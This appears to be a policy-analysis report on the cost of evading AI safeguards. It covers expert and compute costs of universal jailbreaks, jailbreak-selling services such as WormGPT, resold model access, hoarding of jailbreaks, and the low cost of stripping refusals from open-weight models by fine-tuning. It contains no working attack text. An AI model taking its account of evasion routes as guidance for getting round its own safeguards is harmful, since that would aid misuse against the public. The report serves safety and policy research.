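AISI measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which captures adaptive attacks by skilled people. The figures it published in December 2025 cover models released in 2024 and 2025.

The rise in biology from 10 minutes to more than seven hours compares two different tasks. Davies explains that his team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes covered only reusing it, while the seven hours included finding an attack that worked. In the attacker's condition, other people had already borne F for the first model. The improvement is still real, because the second model's developer had evidently blocked the public attack, but it doesn't mean that discovery became 40 times harder.

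AISI's other comparisons fit FAR.AI's results well. On one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some of the latest models from different developers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. Davies attributes the progress in safeguards to targeted work by developers, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

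At the same $100 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $700, a twentieth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the strongest models. The two teams tested different models, so the gap may partly reflect better safeguards in 2026. But a skilled person could quite possibly find an attack in a day that a much more expensive random search would miss.

The hours experts need to break a model are a poor guide to what other people would need. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and only about a quarter of the participants broke any model. They averaged one success for every 36 messages, ranging from about one in nine against the weakest model to one in 330 against the strongest.

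### Counting computation instead of attempts

An attempt can take far more computing with one attack method than with another, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. A model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes roughly 2 × N × L operations to process a text of length L. The researchers add up the operations of the target model, any model that helps the attacker and the model that judges success. They then plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the computation used so far to find how much it takes to reach 50%.

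Researchers tried three published attack methods on ten small open-weight models, with up to ten attempts per request. Against one model with 8 billion parameters, the least efficient method needed about 504 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, and the most efficient needed about 26 trillion. The most efficient method also succeeded more often within ten attempts, 90% of the time compared with 54% for the least efficient.

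A defence should therefore be judged by how much it raises the cost of the cheapest attack, not by the average across methods, because an attacker who is free to choose will use the cheapest. Extra safety training on another small model raised the cost of the cheapest method by only 16%. It raised the cost of a second method by 43% and made a third work better, since that method reached 50% only on the safety-trained version.

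Computation is less useful for comparing models of different sizes. The method that used the most computation needed 20 times as much against a 7-billion-parameter model as against a half-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase probably comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance. In addition, someone who attacks a closed model pays the developer's price per request, regardless of how much computation the request uses.

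### The jailbreak tax

FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. If jailbreaks made models much less capable, attackers would get poor answers for their money. Earlier research found such a loss of quality, known as the jailbreak tax.

Jailbreaking has reduced models' performance less as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. They asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its usual score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum level of reasoning, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set than the older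 Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

The tax lowers p in the attacker's condition. If the chance of success falls in proportion to the model's score, an attack with an expected gain of $400 would be worth about $268 after Haiku's loss and $369 after Opus's. Real attacks may not follow that proportion, because one mistake can ruin a long procedure, while a slightly worse answer to a simple question may not matter.

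Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on difficult tasks. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on an agentic task. So the tax may still hinder long, complicated projects, though the evidence for relying on it is weak.

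The size of the tax also depends on the jailbreak. On 25 harmful biology requests, the strongest jailbreak got past Anthropic's filters 92–100% of the time and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. Some jailbreaks that were more cumbersome got past the filters 52–92% of the time but reduced performance by about a third. Attackers who can't find or buy the best jailbreak therefore lose more of the model's capability, until someone shares that jailbreak with them. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe.

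Cost and quality therefore need separate measures. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It would grade jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, much as security teams already score software flaws.

### Is evasion cost falling?

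Safeguards have become more expensive to evade at the developers that worked hardest on them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test, also withstood every candidate attack. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on several layers of defence, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

Other developers' safeguards have remained easy to break. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged, so attackers did not have to find a new one. Over the same period, Grok 4.5 eliminated the universal jailbreaks in biology that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

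A developer with weak safeguards may be able to catch up quickly. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 had entered its security ranking at the bottom in August. On F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which cover newer models, Grok 4.7 is third. When Gray Swan tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November, 6.2% of attempts on biological weapons and 5.7% of attempts on chemical weapons succeeded, compared with 2.9% and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results can't be converted into the dollar cost of a universal jailbreak, but FAR.AI's July prices may already be too low for the newest Grok and Gemini models.

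The cost of evading safeguards is therefore not falling in general, and it has risen a great deal for biological misuse of the best-defended models. But an attacker who is willing to use any capable model can choose the one whose safeguards cost the least to break, and someone else had already broken DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

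## How far does one jailbreak travel?

An attacker who gets someone else's jailbreak can avoid most of the cost of finding one. The finder may publish or sell it, or someone may build it into a service, as Blackhole's author did with exploits, so that customers type in their requests and never see the jailbreak. The jailbreak may also work on models, or for kinds of harm, that its finder never tried.

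### Transfer between models and domains

The claim that jailbreaks transfer widely goes back to Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used an automated search to find jailbreaks for open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, and found that these often worked on closed models such as ChatGPT too.

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that this kind of transfer has weakened as developers' training methods have diverged. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a failed transfer, using an attack image built with an open-weight model of 7 billion parameters. With the image, GPT-5's rate of compliance with the test requests rose only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. The high rates without an attack suggest that many of the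 requests were mild. The paper attributes the failure to the difference in size between the models, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the work on a much larger one.

Transfer between open-weight models still seems common. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests programs that learn which of many known jailbreaks work best. Training a program on requests from other domains, instead of the one it was attacking, changed the average success rate by about 6% at most. What the programs learned also transferred from small models to larger ones in the same family, and between models from different companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3. Searching on a free model is cheap and carries no risk of a ban, so this transfer lowers F. But success on a downloaded model is weak evidence that a jailbreak will get past the filters around a hosted one.

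FAR.AI's results are better evidence of transfer between leading closed models, because Timm and colleagues tried the same 500 expert-built candidates on all four. Since 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least 116 worked on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. But the attacks that got past the weak safeguards on those two models did not work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

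Most of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI's random search found were universal in only one domain. The expert's jailbreaks were much more likely to work in three or more domains, and a few jailbreaks worked in all four domains other than biology. Some building blocks raised the success rate on both weak models in every domain, while others had mixed effects. Gleave thinks people are still better than automated search at recognising a pattern that will generalise. He also points out that people who write ransomware are not usually the people who build bombs. A jailbreak that works in both domains therefore spreads the cost F across two separate groups of possible users.

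The idea behind a jailbreak usually travels further than its exact wording. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public material they collected because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs 1,697 human-found attacks against 26 models and reports an average success rate of 7.2%. The figure depends on which attacks and models 0DIN chose, but it suggests that someone who downloads an old jailbreak will usually have to adapt it or try several. Publishing a jailbreak therefore removes only part of F, unless the developer doesn't block even public attacks, as *Security Stress Test* found with DeepSeek.

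### Jailbreaks sold as a service

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models. They searched nine underground markets and forums and collected 13,353 listings up to October 2023. Only 25 advertised such a service. Eleven sellers offered 14 services between them, which wrote malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Monthly subscriptions cost from about $65 to $199.

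As far as Lin and colleagues could tell, the sellers had not built their own models. At least four services ran on OpenAI's models, and another seemed to use an open-weight model without safeguards. The sellers therefore depended on their suppliers, and three services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. Two more lost their websites, so by March only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still available.

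The best-known service, WormGPT, received 84 cryptocurrency payments worth $28,325 in just under two months of 2023. That is about $16,000 a month from at most 84 customers, whereas Paunch reportedly made $50,000 a month from Blackhole. Some of WormGPT's income may have come from cheating buyers. Lin and colleagues paid for it and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same.

Free versions were far more common than paid ones. On Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot, Lin and colleagues found 198 that produced malicious material. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. Putting a jailbreak in a chatbot did not keep it secret for long. The jailbreak was publicly visible for 143 of the 198, and the researchers recovered the hidden text from another 54. A rival could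 have done the same and competed with the original seller without having to find a jailbreak independently.

These services date from a time when models were much weaker, and a free chatbot that writes a phishing email is very different from a universal jailbreak of a 2026 model. They show that such services can be cheap and widely used when safeguards are weak, but they are little help in estimating what anyone would pay for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

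### Resold access

Resellers sell ordinary access to a closed model, often to people in countries where the developer does not offer it. Illicit resellers use stolen, fake or shared accounts. The buyer still needs a jailbreak to get past the model's safeguards, but a ban falls on the reseller's account, so the buyer's expected punishment drops. Gleave says that everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, although Anthropic has blocked users there.

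Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial sellers in the code published with research papers. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where access is restricted, so the size of this trade is a poor measure of misuse. The operators of 15 services did not clearly identify themselves, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

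The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services. They identified each model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, a method that was right 96% of the time in a trial where they already knew which model was answering. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 seemed to be supplying GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

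Nearly half of the cases tested were mismatches, but in four of those 11, the customer seemed to get a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini. In the other seven, or 29% of the cases tested, the model seemed to be weaker or older. A mismatch doesn't prove that the seller meant to deceive, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend these rates to the 14 services they didn't test.

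All three resellers seemed to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them it answered only 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% when the researchers bought access from Google. An attacker who relied on resold access would also have got less from jailbreaks. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the answers extracted by the most effective jailbreak scored 0.90 on Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers. The cause of these differences is unknown.

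Resellers reportedly charge 70–90% less than developers. Such a discount lowers c only if the customer gets the advertised model. A reseller can also cut prices by supplying a small free model instead.

### Why dishonest sellers keep a market small

Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in 2009 that cheats act as a tax on every deal in an underground market. Buyers who can't tell honest sellers from cheats will pay less to all of them. Honest sellers then earn too little and leave, or deal only with people they already trust. This leaves newcomers and the people who cheat them in the open market, so counting adverts there greatly overstates the amount of real trade.

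The invented example from the start of this report shows how the tax works. With 100 people sharing a $14,000 discovery, each pays $140 for the jailbreak and $150 for everything else, and expects to gain $400. If a share r of sellers are cheats, a buyer has to pay 1/(1 − r) times on average before getting a jailbreak that works, so the total cost is

140 / (1 − r) + 150

Lin and colleagues completed seven purchases and lost their money on three others. If the risk of fraud, r, is 30%, the total cost is $350 and buyers still act, but at 50% it rises to $430 and they stop. An honest seller who loses customers has to charge the rest more, which can drive even more of them away. With only 56 customers left, the price would be $250 each, and even a small risk of fraud would put off the remaining buyers.

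Buyers can't easily test a jailbreak before they pay for it, because a seller who shows them the text has given it away. That is a reason to rent out a service instead, and some of the services that Lin and colleagues found offered free trials. But a buyer can't be sure from a trial which model the service uses. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the open-weight model that one reseller seemed to be supplying in its place. The two models scored 45% and 43% on difficult science questions, and differed clearly only on competition mathematics, where they scored 14% and 3%. A novice who wants help with something he doesn't understand is even less able to judge the answers.

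Checking jailbreaks is hard work even for a specialist. 0DIN rejects 83% of submissions from researchers, though some of those are probably duplicates or outside its rules rather than fakes. A criminal buyer has no comparable staff to do this sorting.

Exploit sellers faced the same problem and partly solved it by using forums that vetted their members and middlemen who held the money. Jailbreak sellers could do the same, but these arrangements favour people with a reputation, which novices lack. Cheats make it harder for a novice to buy a good jailbreak, but they don't stop people from publishing jailbreaks for free. A novice who finds a working one on a public forum has spent time but no money.

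### How jailbreaks differ from exploits

Jailbreaks and exploits are similarly easy to copy, but they differ in how defenders fix them and in what each use reveals. The lessons of the exploit-kit trade therefore apply best to copying.

| | Exploit | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must install the fix? | Every user of the software | Only the developer |
| How long does repair take? | Often many months | Potentially a day, if the developer acts |
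| Does use reveal the method? | To the victim's computer, where nobody may be looking | To the developer, which receives the full text |
| Can a buyer check it? | Yes, on a test computer | Partly: compliance is easy to see, accuracy is not |
| How long does it keep its value? | Sometimes years | Until a fix or a new model blocks it |

The kits kept selling because users were slow to install fixes, and Gleave says some hospitals still take over a year. Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so once the developer blocks a jailbreak, it stops working for everyone at once, including people who just bought it. But nobody can centrally fix copies of an open-weight model.

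Selling a jailbreak widely is therefore risky for the seller. Suppose each use has a chance q of leading the developer to find and block it. The jailbreak will last for 1/q uses on average, so the discovery cost, F, comes to F × q per use. If F is $14,000, each use has to cover $140 when the developer catches one use in 100, and $700 when it catches one in 20. In the invented example, a buyer can afford no more than $250, so the seller loses money once the developer catches more than about one use in 56. Kit authors limited their number of clients because of a similar risk, but their exploits did not pass through the software maker's servers every time.

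This calculation assumes that the developer looks for new jailbreaks and acts on what it finds, which some developers don't do. For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, q is close to zero, and a jailbreak can spread as widely as an exploit for unpatched software.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

If using a jailbreak exposes it, a capable group might prefer to save it for later. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some groups probably do. Models are becoming more useful to attackers, so a jailbreak may be worth more next year than today. If groups are saving their jailbreaks, tests that rely on the attacks now in circulation overestimate how strong safeguards are.

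The essay turns this into a simple model. An attacker who waits Δ months faces two opposing effects. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Meanwhile, the value of using it rises by one unit each time models' capabilities double, which takes τ months. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay, found by setting the derivative to zero, is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research group METR of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. The results then depend only on h.

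| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | Same |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If the half-life is shorter than about three months, an attacker never benefits from waiting. The essay cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that the median zero-day exploit survives for about five years before someone discovers and discloses the flaw. With a half-life that long, an attacker would do best to wait nearly seven years, though few would. Jailbreaks of hosted models are also unlikely to last that long, since developers replace the models every few months.

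FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 offers a small check on h. A biology jailbreak saved for the new model would have stopped working. In the other four domains, where Grok's safeguards had not improved, a saved jailbreak would probably have worked, but there was little reason to save one because a replacement cost a few hundred dollars at most.

Hoarding a jailbreak makes most sense when it takes a lot of work to find and keeps working for a long time, but these conditions tend not to occur together. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards, and he expects people to increasingly treat such jailbreaks like zero-day exploits. But these two developers have also worked hardest on improving their safeguards, which shortens h.

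The essay's model also leaves out reasons to act early. In the model, an attacker uses the jailbreak once, now or later, but a careful attacker might use it quietly for months. A criminal business needs income in the meantime, and a group with a political aim may have a date in mind. However, there would be more reason to wait if a future system could do something that today's cannot do at all, because the value of misuse could then grow faster than in the model. States and well-funded groups can wait most easily.

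A jailbreak that is kept secret does not help novices, but a skilled group could use it to get past safeguards that had seemed to hold. Developers could look for this kind of hoarding by testing each newly detected jailbreak on their older models. If it works on models from a year ago, someone may have been saving it, though the attacker might equally have found it last week.

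## What can an attacker use instead of a well-guarded model?

The cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 matters only to an attacker who needs that model. Someone who wants help with a phishing email can choose among dozens of models, and a rational attacker will compare the total cost of using each one.

### The lowest-cost rule

For a given task k, the attacker pays

C(k) = min (a_m + e_m + u_m), taken over every model m that can do task k

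Here a_m is the cost of getting access to model m, e_m is its evasion cost, including any punishment its developer can impose, and u_m is its computing cost. Raising e_m for one model raises C(k) only if that model is currently the cheapest, and only until another becomes cheaper.

FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs a median of $164 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,200 for Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break, an attacker with a task that Grok 4.5 does equally well would still pay about $164. SpaceXAI could raise that price by improving Grok's safeguards, but once it passed a few hundred dollars, attackers would do better to switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

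Open-weight models can cost attackers less than closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Safeguards barely hindered AISI when it tested recent open-weight models. So for these tasks, Opus 4.6 would be the worse choice even if its safeguards cost nothing to evade. Anthropic's safeguards may still stop people who try only the model they already use, but they don't raise the cost for anyone willing to switch models.

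The rule gives the opposite result when only guarded models are good enough. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight model from Moonshot AI on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 built no exploits of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models built 20 on average, with their developers' outer layers of safeguards switched off. An attacker who wanted an AI model to build such exploits therefore had to break a guarded one, and the minimum cost was that of breaking the cheapest model capable of the work.

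### When a weaker model will do

Many tasks fall between these cases, because a weaker model can do them but fails more often. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

AISI's figures put the cost of a run at $46 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $85 on Opus 4.6, a closed one. Suppose an attacker succeeds in one run in ten on the open model and six in ten on the closed one. A successful attack then takes ten runs on average on the open model, or $460, and 1.7 runs on the closed model, or about $142. The closed model saves about $318 per successful attack, so someone planning a single attack will switch to the open model if evading the closed model's safeguards costs more than that. Someone planning 100 attacks would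 pay up to $31,800 for a jailbreak that lasted through all of them. Safeguards thus tend to push occasional attackers towards weaker models first, while frequent attackers have more reason to jailbreak the stronger one.

This calculation assumes that an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, as in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts could alert the victim. The weaker model would then be a worse substitute, and the stronger model's safeguards would matter more.

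Attackers can also improve a weaker model. Wei reports in *The "Bubble" of Risk* that about $36 of computing raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by over 40%. Developers also keep releasing new open-weight models. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Three months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed on Chrome, also starting from known fixes. The two browsers may not be equally hard to attack, but closed models' monopoly on this kind of work seems to have lasted only months.

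### What it costs to remove open-weight safeguards

AISI's experts took about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours, 15 times as long, for a well-defended closed one. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $33 for the open-weight model and $500 for the closed one. Some badly defended closed models took 30 minutes, so the open-weight model was not much easier to break than those.

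People who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals permanently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, for under $200 of computing. The price has stayed low for far more capable models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in which an expert cut refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing.

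With labour at $100 an hour, that comes to at most $1,500. This is more than a 20-minute jailbreak costs, but if 100 people share the modified copy, it comes to at most $15 each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But one skilled person can do the work for any number of novices, as the developers of exploit kits did.

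For some tasks, an attacker has few safeguards to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the unmodified model refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

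Developers don't yet have a reliable way to stop people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes attempts to make removal almost as laborious as retraining the model, but researchers have broken leading methods with very little additional training. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. If that works, the model can't do the task at all, so it is no longer an option for the attacker. AISI has seen early evidence for this approach but says it is unclear how well it would work in practice.

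*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open-weight models is misdirected, because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models (train them further on their own examples). Researchers undermined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than $0.20. A closed model's evasion cost is indeed only as high as that of its weakest form of access. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and a company can restrict or withdraw its fine-tuning service but can't recall downloaded weights.

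Computing power is a bigger obstacle for some attackers. AISI's low prices for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are the ones the developers advertise for their own hosted services. Someone with a modified copy has to run it elsewhere, and Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the most capable models need specialised hardware. That obstacle shrinks with time. The research group Epoch AI lists an August 2025 finding on its *Open-weight models* page that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

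### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models determines how many tasks only a guarded model can do. Researchers usually measure this gap as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

On general capability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 in early December. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the lag over the first months of the year. For hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combined several tests into an index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported Lyptus Research's results on 291 tasks.

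| Source | Published | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder | 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
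| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on its long simulated attacks. AISI has suggested two reasons for such differences. Developers who trail the leaders may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and open models may struggle more with long tasks. Serious attacks tend to be long, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to them. However, AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

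It is uncertain whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, but Lee and Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much capability an attacker gives up. Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag was equivalent to 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models start to improve faster, the same lag will put more tasks out of an open model's reach.

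The evidence on biology is thinner. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found that it had similar capabilities in areas with dangerous uses to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out seven to nine weeks earlier. CAISI's results also suggest a smaller gap in scientific knowledge than in hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%, while on building exploits GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. But a test can't show much of a gap when every model scores above 90%, and answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. If the lag in biology is short, the safeguards developers have spent the most on protect a lead of only a few months.

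### What is a delay worth?

Rescorla concludes that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, since they can turn to open models, and that policy should concentrate on limiting the resulting harm. The lowest-cost rule supports this conclusion for anything an open-weight model can already do, but not for the newest capabilities, on which the case for strong safeguards mostly depends.

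AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still give defenders time to prepare. The cost of developing any given capability falls quickly, so some poorly guarded model will eventually have it, but the safeguards can delay this. During the delay, called an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the guarded model themselves, for example to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that making the most of such buffers is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

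More broadly, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that societies typically adapt to the risks of a new technology over time, so governments and companies should build the capacity to adapt to AI as well as trying to limit what it can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force. It could be enforced to a degree only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, whereas model weights are a file that anyone can copy.

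A six-month delay prevents six months of harm even if defenders do nothing in that time. If they use the time to fix half the weaknesses that attackers would have used, the delay also reduces harm in later months.

Critics doubt that defenders can move fast enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this claim overstated and says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

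The history of exploit kits partly supports Papadatos. Attackers using the kits found plenty of victims through flaws that had often been public for longer than a cyber lag of six or seven months. A lag of that length is long enough to protect people whose browsers update automatically, but not the hospitals that are slowest to update.

Other critics want a longer buffer. One reader asked Toner why society shouldn't slow AI development if coordination is possible, since people can't be expected to adapt exponentially just because technology improves that way. Another worried that it may be impossible to regain control of capabilities once they have spread. Some developers voluntarily delay releases, but not for long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its security controls, a short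 delay compared with a lag of six or seven months.

Like an open-weight release, a closed model with the same capability ends a buffer the day it comes out if it can be jailbroken for $164. The best-defended developers therefore can't guarantee any delay by themselves. The delay lasts only as long as every developer with an equally capable model keeps its safeguards strong.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reviews "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that tested defenders' speed in autumn 2026. His best guess is that efforts to fix the flaws have accelerated, and he reads reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working. But he also expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Each more capable closed model starts another buffer, and teams that haven't finished fixing the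 last set of flaws will enter it with a backlog.

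## How can a jailbreak's price be turned into an estimate of risk?

A jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find is harder to get than one that costs $164, but neither price is enough to estimate how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how long they will keep trying and what they could have done without the AI model. Timm and colleagues set only a minimum standard for safeguards, and they note that a full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs detailed modelling of the risk. Clymer and colleagues built such a risk model in May 2025 and called it an uplift model.

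### From evasion time to expected harm

The uplift model covers novices who want to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation uses these inputs:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers will invest
- p(t), the chance of success after investing time t, with one curve for attackers who have no AI model (p_none) and another for those with an unguarded one (p_pre)
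- E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests

Experts on the threat estimate the first three inputs and p_none. Tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p_pre. E(r) comes from a red team, a group of people the developer pays to attack its safeguards. The team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to harm. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester, it instead adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

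The expected harm per year without the AI model is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

and with the guarded model it is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R_post − R_none. The paper prints p_pre in the first of these formulas, but this must be a mistake, because p_pre describes attackers who have the model.

The remaining step is to find p_post, the success curve for the guarded model. If a novice makes Q useful requests per day, r requests take r/Q days on an unguarded model and r/Q + E(r) days on a guarded one. So

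p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, the most that Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical experts think would be useful. He would need 28 days to make 84 requests. If evading the safeguards took another 56 days, he would have the same chance of success on day 84 as he would have had on day 28 with an unguarded model. The safeguards shift the curve of his chance of success over time to the right, and people who give up before then never benefit.

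### Three groups of attackers

In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and a safeguard takes each of them eight weeks to evade.

| Time invested | Attackers per year | Chance of success with no AI model | With an unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 15 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 5 | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.40** | **1.90** | **0.55** |

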